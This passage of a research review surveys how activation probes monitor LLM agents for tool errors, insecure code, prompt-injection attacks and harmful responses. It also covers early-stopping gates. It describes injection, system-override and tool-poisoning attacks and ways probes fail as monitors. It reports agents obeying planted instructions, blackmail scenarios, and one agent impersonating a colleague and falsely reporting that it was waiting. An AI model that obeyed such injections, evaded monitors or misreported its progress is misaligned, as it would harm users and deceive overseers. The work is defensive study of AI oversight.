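A second probe classified the next tool action as low, medium or high risk, where risk means what the tool could do, not whether the call was a mistake. Its accuracy was 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, while labelling every action "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. The probe was still more useful, because it correctly classified about 70% of the high-risk actions in both models.

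In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) used probes to predict wrong tool calls directly. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel while an attacker may interfere. They trained the probes only on ordinary runs, then tested them on tasks that were not in the training data, both in ordinary runs and under three adversarial conditions: instructions hidden in the data that the agent reads (prompt injection), a conflicting system instruction (system override) and manipulated tools (tool poisoning).

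The main rival was the entropy of the model's token probabilities, averaged over the call. Each cell gives the AUROC of the probe, followed by that of entropy:

| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
| System override | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 |
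| Tool poisoning | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

Entropy outperformed the probes in all twelve combinations of model and condition. The probes were mediocre at best on ordinary runs, and prompt injection and tool poisoning changed their performance little. Only the system override lowered it for all three models, most of all for Qwen2.5-14B, where it fell to 0.431. That figure would mean that the probe tends to score wrong calls lower than correct ones, but it is the worst of twelve results and is based on 309 calls, so the probe's ranking may just have become uninformative.

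Bhandari and Lingthep also compared the probe with the average log-probability of the call's tokens and with disagreement among four sampled calls. Using two performance measures, they made 72 comparisons in all, and six remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All six concern Qwen2.5-14B under the system override, so they reflect a single failure of the probe, measured in two ways against three baselines. A second statistical procedure found 22 clear differences. The evidence for this one failure is strong, but the evidence that entropy is generally better comes mostly from how consistently it outperformed the probe.

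The design puts the probe at a disadvantage. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written the call, whereas entropy is measured on the call itself. Both signals are available before the call is executed, so the comparison is fair as a practical test. But it doesn't show that activations contain less information than entropy, because it didn't test activations at the end of the call, as Yeats and colleagues did. The probe also used only the last layer, which was not the best one in their experiments.

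The training sets were very small as well. The three models together supplied 1,027 ordinary steps, and most probes were specific to one step number. With a fifth of the 96 tasks held out, such a probe could learn from at most 77 tasks, while each Qwen2.5-7B activation has 3,584 numbers. The comparison also leaves out 311 steps at which the agent should have called a tool but didn't. Entropy can't score these steps because there is no call to measure, so the probe could have had an advantage on them.

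The label may be too strict for both methods. A step counts as correct only if its calls match the reference in number, order and arguments, so a valid alternative way of doing the task counts as an error. One harmless extra lookup might also misalign the later calls with the reference. The high reported average precision suggests that more than half of Qwen2.5-7B's calls on ordinary runs were labelled as errors. All the scores also pool calls from different tasks. The imaginary probe that recognised only hard episodes scored 0.72 in such a pool, more than any of these probes scored on ordinary runs.

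### Insecure code

Code that a model writes can still have hidden faults even if it runs and passes its tests. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) had five open models read finished Python functions and trained a linear probe on each model's activations to recognise security flaws. The model reading the code doesn't have to be the one that wrote it, so a company could use this method to check code from a closed model.

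The probes were trained on functions from before and after a security fix. The fixes covered four types of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. On new functions with the same types of weakness, the probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85. A harder test used 147 disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing a single function. The probes scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one in 61% to 67% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

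The result is modest, but the test is strict because the two versions do the same job in the same project, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting a difficult or risky kind of program. The probe could still be relying on superficial differences such as length, since a fix often adds a check that makes the function longer. A comparison with a predictor that uses only length would show whether this explains the result.

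When asked directly whether the code was vulnerable, the models gave the same written answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of the pairs. Much of the probe's advantage disappeared when Wiryadi let the model reason first and then compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The probe still ranked more pairs correctly for all five models, but the difference was significant for only one.

A reviewer normally sees one function without its corrected version and needs a threshold that works across different programs. Wiryadi leaves this case to future work. Preliminary tests on weaknesses that occur mostly in C and C++ gave results no better than chance.

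These probes detect flaws in existing code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses probes for a harder task, which is to predict, before the model writes any code, whether that code will work and be secure. The probes use the activations at the last token of the prompt.

### Finding the failing step afterwards

Once a run has failed, someone may want to know where it went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark for this purpose, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and human annotators marked one decisive mistake in each. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave the finished transcripts to small models that had taken no part in the runs. A linear probe scored the activation at the last token of each step, and the step with the highest score was the prediction. This table shows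 how often different methods named the marked step:

| Method | Short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Long transcripts (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on seven small models | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| The same models, best of three prompts | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Larger commercial models, one prompt | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The probes do much better than guessing and better than asking the same models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information that their answers leave out. But the probe was trained on transcripts with marked steps and the prompted models weren't, so the probe may also have learned the annotators' habits. If annotators often mark early steps, a probe that detects position would score higher. A predictor that always names the most commonly marked position would be a useful baseline. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long transcripts,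 so the best result on long transcripts (8 of 28) is compatible with a true accuracy from about 15% to 47%.

Zheng and colleagues' second method gives more direct evidence that the models can use this information. It finds attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that tend to focus on the marked step, then gives the step they focus on more weight in the model's answer. This raised the small models' accuracy to 22–38% on short transcripts and 11–29% on long ones, although choosing the heads also depended on marked examples.

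These models process text from left to right, so the activation at a step contains nothing about later steps, and the probe could calculate the same scores during the run. But choosing the highest score requires the complete run and the knowledge that it failed. A live monitor would instead need a threshold that works for every step of every run, including successful ones, and the accuracies above don't measure how well such a threshold would work.

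Reading from left to right also limits how well such a probe can identify decisive mistakes in hindsight, because whether a mistake was decisive depends on what happened next, and an activation at the moment of the mistake can't include later events. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or between seven and eight per run, of which only one per run counted as critical. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, while 104 persisted to the end and 22 had no further effect.

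### Disagreement about which step failed

Low accuracy in failure attribution may also result from the label, because more than one step can reasonably be called the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The failing step could be the renaming, the misdirected message, or the first turn in which the agent should have checked why nobody answered, and each choice suggests a different remedy.

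A formal definition doesn't remove the ambiguity. Qi and colleagues, following Who&When, call an error decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and everything afterwards had gone well. The critical error is the earliest decisive one. Taken literally, this seems to pick the first error in every run, even one the agent repaired, because a run succeeds if its first error is corrected and everything afterwards goes well. In practice, Qi and colleagues tell annotators to set repaired mistakes aside, so the annotators have to judge what caused the failure.

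How well people agree on the critical step depends on the task. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark the critical step in each of 486 failed runs. The annotators' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for much longer coding tasks.

Wang and colleagues asked a different question about 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run they recorded the origin, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs, it compared with the human label as follows:

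| Position of the origin | Runs |
|---|---|
| Same step as the human label | 40 |
| Earlier | 37 |
| Later | 11 |

When the origin was earlier than the marked step, the plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, which the agents then acted on at the marked step. When the origin was later, the marked step was usually a real error that the agents had repaired, and a different error caused the failure. The two labels were within one step of each other in 66% of the short runs and 45% of the long ones.

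The study used a language model, Claude, as its annotator and did not check how well Claude agrees with people given the same instructions. Some of the differences may therefore be Claude's mistakes, but many follow from the definitions. A method that found every one of Wang and colleagues' origins would score only 45% against the human labels, about the same as the best probes on short transcripts.

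In some runs, no agent takes a decisive step. Wang and colleagues used a text search, which didn't depend on the annotator, and found that 26 of the 58 long runs in Who&When ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent in all 25, and in 21 of those it wasn't the agent whose request the filter rejected. Zheng and colleagues tested their probes on 28 long transcripts from this collection. If these are a typical sample, about 12 of them ended this way, and a probe that identified the labelled step would be scored as correct even though the label may be wrong.

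One could also define a wrong action by its effect on the chance of success, using sampled continuations like those of Kaur and colleagues. If six out of ten continuations succeed from the point before an action and two out of ten from the point after it, the action lowered the estimated chance of success by 40 percentage points. This definition avoids arguments about blame, and the label would account for how often the agent recovers. It requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, and many continuations for every step. With ten continuations from each point, the margin of error for that difference is about 39 points, and with a hundred it is about 12.

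## Recognising a risky situation and predicting a harmful action

An agent can carry out a harmful action without error. If an email tells it to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger and it obeys, the tool call may be valid in every detail. Probes meant to warn of such actions are often trained to detect something easier to label, such as whether the email contained the instruction. They can detect that condition almost perfectly and still be poor at predicting what the agent will do.

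### Three kinds of label

Suppose researchers want a probe to warn that an email assistant is about to leak data. They could label its runs in three ways:

| Label | A positive case | What a perfect score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The email contains a planted instruction to leak data | The probe recognises such emails |
| Model | The assistant runs on a model trained to leak data | The probe tells this model from the original |
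| Behaviour | The assistant goes on to send the data | The probe predicts the leak |

Input and model labels are easy to assign because the researchers planted the instruction or trained the model themselves. A behaviour label requires running the agent and checking what it did. A behaviour label can differ from the other two, since an agent may ignore a planted instruction and a model trained to leak data may behave normally on most tasks. If an experiment tells some agents to collude, labelling the agents that received the instruction doesn't identify which ones colluded.

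### What a shared prefix rules out

Language models of the usual kind process text from left to right, so the activation at token t depends only on the tokens up to t and on the model's weights θ:

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ; θ).

Two runs of the same model form a minimal pair if they differ in a single input. For example, two runs might share every token up to the end of step four. In step five, one agent opens an email with a planted instruction and leaks the data, while the other opens a harmless newsletter. At the end of step four, the two runs' activations are identical apart from rounding, so any probe gives both runs the same score. If a probe raises an alarm at that point in the harmful run, it also raises one in the harmless run, so it can't be responding to the coming leak.

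Random sampling can also make runs that start identically end differently, as in the school-trip example, which limits the AUROC of any probe that reads only the prompt. Suppose half the prompts lead to a harmful action 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that estimated these probabilities perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.90. With probabilities of 70% and 30%, the best possible AUROC would be 0.70. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) draws a related distinction between properties of the current run and the distribution of behaviour over reruns, and trains a separate forecaster to predict that distribution.

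These limits don't apply to a probe trained to identify which model produced the activations. Two models with different weights compute different activations from the same text, so a probe can tell them apart even on a prompt that both would answer the same way. A perfect score at telling the models apart is therefore not evidence that the probe can predict which answers will be harmful.

### Three probes that did not become early warnings

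*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tested whether three kinds of reading of a model's internal state could predict harmful text or tool actions before the model generated them.

For the first, they took a direction in activation space that separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model with an AUROC of 1.000. They then applied its threshold to 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, and it raised no alarms. It also raised none in 342 cases where researchers had written the start of an unsafe response and the model continued it unsafely. If those 342 cases were independent, the true alarm rate for such cases would very likely be below 1%.

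This rules out the direction as an alarm at that threshold. The scores could still contain some information about behaviour, because unsafe continuations might score slightly higher than safe ones while all of them stay below the threshold. Computing the AUROC between safe and unsafe continuations would test this.

In the second test, Fomin and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of an unsafe opening. Probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801, but was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained probes on one subject area and tested them on another, five of the six possible pairings showed no gain.

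A probe could get scores like these by recognising the subject area alone. The six ordered pairings imply three areas. In an invented example, suppose the areas are equally large and the model continues unsafely in 95%, 80% and 40% of cases. A predictor that used only the area would have an AUROC of 0.80 and beat the majority guess by 6.7 points, but it would be useless in a new area. The 0.801 is no evidence against this explanation, though the published figures don't prove it either. Comparing safe and unsafe continuations within each area would show whether the probe predicts the model's action or only recognises the area.

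The third test placed Gemma-3-27B in a scenario where it could use a tool to commit blackmail. The researchers used vectors for emotion concepts both to score the model's activations and to steer the model by changing those activations. The scores were plausible measures of emotion. But in a minimal pair of runs, the activations were indistinguishable until the first input that differed, as the shared-prefix argument requires. The emotional tone early in a run therefore could not predict how the run would turn out.

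Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour, so it seemed to offer better evidence. But the effect of steering along emotion directions looked less specific to emotion once Fomin and colleagues compared it with steering along unrelated directions, such as those for cats, weather and sports. If adding a "cats" vector also changes how often a model blackmails someone, part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the activations.

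### Detecting a banner

Input labels cause a further problem when the planted text changes more than the input's meaning. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that operates websites from screenshots. They replayed 80 recorded browsing sessions and added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each. On 20 test sessions, a linear probe separated screenshots with the banner from clean ones at an AUROC of 0.998.

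They then replaced the banner with others of the same size, position and colour, and scored them with the same probe:

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text, only a coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

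The probe distinguished banners of gibberish from clean screenshots as well as it distinguished the attack, so the 0.998 could come entirely from detecting a banner with text on it. The probe may still respond to some of the content, since it scored the malicious banner above the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs. The comparison with gibberish is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.65. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* covers the same experiment.

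The probe scored 0.705 on instructions planted in a page's text and 0.771 on those planted in a tool's output, while a classifier given four facts about each step scored 1.000 on both. One of those facts was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. This difference is always zero for a clean step and positive for an attacked one, which guaranteed the perfect score. A monitor in use has no clean version to compare with. The classifier's score shows that a method can pass this test without reading the planted text, but it doesn't show that the probe relied on length.

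A more informative check compared malicious text with harmless text of similar length in the same place. The probe scored the harmless text higher in 14 of 20 sessions for page text and 17 of 20 for tool output. It had apparently learned to detect added text rather than malicious instructions.

The labels in this experiment record only whether the attack was present. The replay also restored the recorded actions after every step, so the model's response to the attack could not affect the rest of the session. The experiment therefore could not test whether a probe predicts the model's behaviour, even if the probe classified every banner correctly.

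Better training data can remove some of these shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text length were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation. They added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same conversations without the attack, and text formatted like an attack. Across six models, the false-alarm rate on the harmless look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16% in familiar applications. This makes the probe better at recognising attacks, which is different from predicting whether the agent will obey them.

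### Agents that obey and agents that resist

Answering that question requires comparing attacked agents with other attacked agents. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B on office tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Bhandari and Lingthep also used. Of the 280 cases, 40 had no attack. In the other 240, the data the agent read contained a harmful instruction, such as to delete a file. The agent called a harmful tool in 141 of these and resisted in 99.

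Sinha first trained a simple probe on all the cases, with the 141 harmful ones as positives. The probe scores an activation by whether it is closer to the average of the harmful cases or to the average of the rest. It separated resisted attacks from clean cases perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Before the tool call, it flagged all 141 cases in which the agent obeyed the attack, but also all 99 in which the agent resisted. Its AUROC for telling these two groups apart was 0.672.

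The training data help to explain this. If every harmful case involves an attack and some of the harmless ones don't, detecting the attack is an easy way to reduce training errors. Sinha therefore retrained on attacked cases only, so that detecting an attack no longer helped. These are the scores for predicting which attacked agents would obey:

| Predictor | Training cases | AUROC, random split | AUROC, split by user task |
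|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-average probe | All | 0.672 | – |
| Nearest-average probe | Attacked only | 0.763 | 0.747 |
| Logistic probe | Attacked only | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Classifier on the words of the prompt | Attacked only | 0.855 | 0.780 |

The activations therefore contain a usable signal before the model acts. About half of the rise from 0.672 to 0.853 came with the new training data and the rest with the switch to logistic regression. The text classifier did about as well as the best probe, so most of what the probe found in the activations was also available from the wording.

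On attacked cases only, with the data split by user task, the logistic probe scored 0.856 on Mistral-7B and 0.905 on OLMo-2-7B, while text classifiers scored 0.806 and 0.905. When Sinha asked Qwen to forecast its own next action, it did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.615, although it recognised the attacks almost perfectly.

The agents always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt had one fixed outcome and the ceiling from random sampling didn't apply. The experiment tests whether probes can predict which attacks the model will obey, as a monitor must do to block an action before the model generates it. The probes' performance on new kinds of task is less certain. On travel tasks, the logistic probe fell to 0.684 and the nearest-average probe scored 0.837, but the agent obeyed only 15 attacks there.

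Sinha suggests the choice of training cases as one possible explanation for the negative results of Fomin and colleagues, but did not re-analyse their data. The explanation fits the Qwen direction well, because that direction came from comparing two models rather than safe and unsafe actions. It fits the Llama result less well, where even the best probe for future behaviour barely beat always guessing the majority class.

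A defence that detects attacks without predicting whether the model will follow them can reject inputs needlessly. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of attacked inputs that a defence rejects even though the model would have resisted them. For Sinha's first probe, this share would be 99 out of 99. *BASIS* uses two probes on the model's attention patterns, one to detect an attack and one to predict whether the model will follow it, and rejects an input only if both are positive. It reports far fewer needless rejections, with nearly perfect detection of attacks.

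An attack detector can also perform worst on the attacks that succeed. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested detectors on successful and failed attacks separately, comparing each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. One detector was a version of PIShield, a linear probe trained to separate clean prompts from attacked ones. Another, Attention Tracker, measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, and is not an activation probe.

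| Detector | Model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield | Gemma 4 26B | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma 4 26B | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The most blatant attacks may be both the easiest for PIShield to detect and the easiest for the model to resist. If so, PIShield's overall score of 0.793 on Qwen would overstate how well it protects the agent. However, the successful and failed attacks used different texts, so differences in wording could also contribute to these gaps.

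A model may also write that a situation is risky and still fail to resist the attack. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 attacked turns that a probe had flagged in Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and then failed to defend against it.

### Forecasts of a model's own behaviour

Some probes can predict behaviour from the prompt, at least when the prompt largely determines it. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write an explanation before answering classification questions. A linear probe on the activations at the prompt's last token predicted which answer the model would eventually give.

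Ashok and May use held-out data to look for the lowest confidence level above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions are right. If the probe's confidence on a new case reaches that level, the system returns the predicted answer at once. Otherwise, the model writes its explanation as usual. Across 27 datasets, this method cut computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

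The same method predicted whether the model would refuse or decline to answer. It made confident predictions for 83% of prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and harmless requests, and for 44% and 15% of prompts from two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. More than 90% of these predictions were correct. Predicting whether an answer would follow a required data format was harder. The probe made confident predictions for over 8% of cases in two of three datasets and for none in the third.

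These labels describe the model's behaviour, but the probes may succeed largely by recognising the situation. Ashok and May told the model to refuse malicious requests. If it nearly always refused them, a probe that recognised malicious requests would predict refusals well without detecting anything about the model's decision. One could check whether the probe does more by testing it only on malicious requests, including some the model refused and some it answered.

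The probe's accuracy was near chance when predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that predicting errors requires knowledge the model lacks. The model's choice between A and B may already be readable from the prompt, but whether B is right also depends on the facts. This failure isn't general, since the results on routing showed that later probes predicted success on mathematics questions quite well.

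When a model reasons at length, a probe can read activations from the reasoning as well as from the prompt. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (*Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, 2026) read the activations of seven reasoning models at every token of the prompt and the reasoning, and predicted whether the final response would be harmful. They call the resulting series of scores a probe trajectory.

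Scores from single tokens were too erratic to be useful, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Chrabąszcz and colleagues therefore keep the highest value so far of each number in the probe's internal vector z:

z̄ₜ = max(z₁, …, zₜ), taken separately for each position in the vector.

A final layer turns z̄ₜ into a probability, which can still fall as the reasoning continues. On a test set of potentially malicious prompts, this method had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for readings at the last token.

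Here too, much of the probe's score may come from recognising harmful content. The researchers trained some of the probes only on texts labelled harmful or harmless, placed in a fixed template, without any model responses to requests. These probes averaged 0.92 across the seven models, against 0.96 for probes trained on whether the model's own response was harmful. The small difference makes the template method attractive because it takes few resources, but it also means that a general detector of harmful content can achieve most of the score.

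Other results suggest that the readings track the reasoning. Predictions of harmful responses improved as the probe processed more of the reasoning, even though all the information from the prompt was available before the reasoning began. On average, the scores also dropped near the start of the reasoning when the model went on to respond safely. Part of this may be visible in the text, because the reasoning before a refusal often includes an explicit decision to refuse.

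Cases are hardest to predict when the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful, or the reverse. Such mismatches made up 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless cases, the probes detected roughly 40% of the harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning and missed the rest. Random flagging at the same rate would catch only 5%, so this result is the study's best evidence that probes can predict harmful responses without relying on harmful wording in the reasoning.

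The study's mathematical predictions, by contrast, were nearly as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end, as would be expected if the probe mainly estimated how hard the problem was. Performance also depended heavily on the data. For Gemma 4 12B, a probe trained on one set of harmful requests scored 0.862 on the matching test and 0.307 on another set. A small classifier trained on the shape of the trajectories from the first set scored 0.802 on the second without using any labels from it, so the readings were still informative there. Training the classifier on labelled trajectories from the second set raised the score to 0.933.

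### Choosing what to review

A probe that only recognises risky situations can still help people choose which conversations to review. Probes in work presented at the Actionable Interpretability workshop flag "high-stakes" conversations, where the text suggests that serious harm is possible. This label doesn't predict what the model will do. The probes were trained on synthetic examples, but they had an average AUROC above 0.91 on real-world data and performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors.

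Suppose ten of 1,000 agent runs contain a planted instruction, and the agent obeys about six of them, the rate in Sinha's office tasks. A perfect attack detector would flag exactly those ten runs. It wouldn't identify which six were harmful, but a reviewer would find all six by reading the ten. Ten runs chosen at random would include a harmful one only about 6% of the time.

False alarms reduce this advantage. Kale and Vishwanath report that standard probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations without an attack, which would give the reviewer another 406 to 792 runs to read. With their improved training data, the rate was 4% to 27%, or about 40 to 267 extra runs, so the reviewer would read 50 to 277 runs in total instead of 1,000. These rates come from familiar applications and a default threshold, so a new service would have to measure its own.

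Reviewers who read only the flagged runs will miss harmful actions that arise without the condition the probe recognises, such as an agent deleting files that no attacker mentioned. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs would help find these actions. In the flagged runs, reviewers can also record which attacks the agent obeyed and which it resisted. A probe that predicts the action itself requires these behaviour labels.

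## When a probe alarm should stop or change a run

How accurate a probe's predictions need to be depends on what happens after the alarm. If the alarm sends a conversation to a reviewer, it can be wrong quite often, because a false alarm wastes only the reviewer's time. If a false alarm stops a run, the user loses a result that the agent would have delivered. An alarm that makes the agent change its approach carries the same risk, and it may also fail to help a run that was going wrong.

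### Six points at which a run can stop

Ruan and colleagues used their probes to stop agents in TextCraft, the crafting game, and WebShop, the simulated shop. After each of the first six rounds, a probe scores the run, and the software stops it if the score is above that round's threshold. The user sets a target for success recall, the share of would-be successes that are allowed to finish. The procedure then looks for the thresholds that save the most tokens while meeting that target.

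It needs recorded runs with known outcomes. Ruan and colleagues use 20% of the tasks to set thresholds, 20% to choose between combinations of thresholds, and 60% for testing. The steps are:

1. Choose a minimum survival rate for each gate, such as 90% of the successful runs that reach it.
2. At each gate, find the lowest threshold for which the recorded runs support that rate with 95% confidence.
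3. Apply all six gates to the second group of tasks, and measure the success recall and the tokens saved.
4. Repeat this for every combination of survival rates. With six possible rates at each of six gates, there are 46,656 combinations.
5. Discard every combination whose success recall is less than two percentage points above the target, and keep the one that saves the most tokens. If none is left, stop no runs at all.

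The confidence calculation in step 2 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for small samples. If k out of n successful runs survive a gate, the lower bound L on the true survival rate is the solution of

Σ C(n, i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from k to n.

If the true rate were L, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. Suppose 80 successful runs reach a gate. For a survival rate of 90%, the gate may stop at most three of them rather than eight (10%), because if it stopped four, the true rate could plausibly be below 90%. For 95%, it may stop none. For 98%, a sample of 80 is too small even if every run survives, so the gate stays inactive.

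The joint search in steps 3 to 5 is necessary because the recall of the whole procedure can't be calculated from the separate gates' survival rates alone. Suppose two gates each pass 98% of successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. With six such gates, the result could be anywhere from 88% to 98%. Multiplying the rates would give the right answer only if the gates' errors were independent, which is unlikely when they score the same run a few moments apart.

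The two-point margin in step 5 guards against luck, since the best of 46,656 combinations will often look better on the validation tasks than it really is. Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of the TextCraft data for Qwen-2.5-7B. Success recall on the test tasks fell below the target in up to 12 of the 20 splits without the margin, depending on the target, and in at most four with it. At a target of 95%, the margin reduced token savings by about ten percentage points.

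### The sample a guarantee requires

Four failures in 20 may be too many for someone who has promised users a minimum recall. For a formal guarantee, Ruan and colleagues freeze the thresholds and test them once on runs that weren't used to choose them. The guarantee then doesn't depend on how many combinations the search tried.

The best possible result of this test is that all n successful runs in the fresh sample survive. If the true success recall were ρ, this would happen with probability ρⁿ. To claim a recall of at least ρ with 95% confidence, we need ρⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln ρ ≤ ln 0.05, and dividing by ln ρ, which is negative, reverses the inequality:

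n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ.

| Success recall to be guaranteed | Successful runs needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |

A better probe doesn't reduce these numbers. They include only successful attempts, so an agent that often fails needs many more attempts in total. Qwen3-1.7B succeeds 22% of the time in ALFWorld, the simulated household, so collecting 299 successes would take about 1,350 attempts.

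These figures hold only if the gates stop none of the successful runs in the sample. If they stop one, the minimum for 95% rises from 59 to 93. A procedure with a true recall of 97% has only about a 17% chance of stopping none of 59 successful runs, so it would usually fail the test even though its true recall is above 95%.

The calculation also treats the runs as independent, but repeated attempts at one task are not, because if the probe is wrong about the task, it may stop all of them. Sampling one attempt per task avoids this problem. The guarantee covers only tasks like those in the sample. Ruan and colleagues note that if the tasks change, the probe, the thresholds and the guarantee all need new labelled data.

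### What early stopping saved

The published savings come from the procedure with the two-point margin, without the additional test on fresh runs. The scores in this table use activations together with behavioural features, although the probe alone did equally well. Each figure is the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 splits:

| Environment and model | Six gates, 90% recall | Best single gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall | Six gates, 97% recall |
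|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% | 31.6% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 6.9% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% | 11.3% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% | 26.4% |

Average success recall on the test tasks stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target throughout. Six gates beat one gate in every row, most clearly in WebShop, where the probes need a round or two before they predict well. At the 95% target, the savings had standard deviations of 7 to 16 points across splits, so a single deployment could save much more or less than the average.

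ALFWorld was the weak case. At a target of 95%, Ruan and colleagues saved 10.7% of tokens with Qwen-2.5-7B, at an average recall of 94.3%. With Qwen3-1.7B they saved 2.4%, because so few runs succeeded that the data rarely justified an active gate. Doing almost nothing is a safe way for such a system to fail, but the training data still cost something. Ruan and colleagues give a formula for when the system pays for itself:

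N = C_data / (s · C̄ − C_mon),

where C_data is the one-time cost of collecting runs and fitting the probes, C̄ the average cost of a run, s the share saved and C_mon the cost of monitoring one run. If collecting 800 runs is the only cost, savings of 45% repay it after about 1,780 further runs. For Qwen3-1.7B in ALFWorld, with 477 recorded runs and savings of 2.4%, it would take nearly 20,000. Ruan and colleagues measured only generated tokens, not time or money.

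Some of the saved tokens come from runs that would have succeeded, so successful runs per token is a fairer measure. Keeping 90% of successes while saving 60.2% of tokens raises this measure by a factor of 0.90 / 0.398, or about 2.3. The factor is about 1.2 for Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop and 1.0, meaning no gain, for Qwen3-1.7B in ALFWorld.

### Solving as many tasks as possible on a fixed budget

Whether stopping a run helps also depends on how else the agent could use the tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore fixed the number of tokens and counted how many different tasks an agent could solve. They replayed the repeated coding runs of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the replay, a policy picks a task, and the program draws one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracts the run's tokens from the budget. The program removes each task from the pool once it is solved.

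The choice of tasks made a large difference. With two million tokens, a policy that worked through Qwen's tasks in turn solved 53.0 on average. A policy that ranked tasks by another model's success rate, divided by the average number of tokens per attempt, solved 166.6. With perfect knowledge of Qwen's own success rates, a policy would have solved 172.9. The ranking used token averages from the complete records, which a new deployment wouldn't have. Relying on another model's success rates can also reduce the number of tasks solved. On the SWE-rebench collection, an adaptive policy solved 46.1 tasks when it started from another model's success rates and 52.5 when it started with no information about difficulty.

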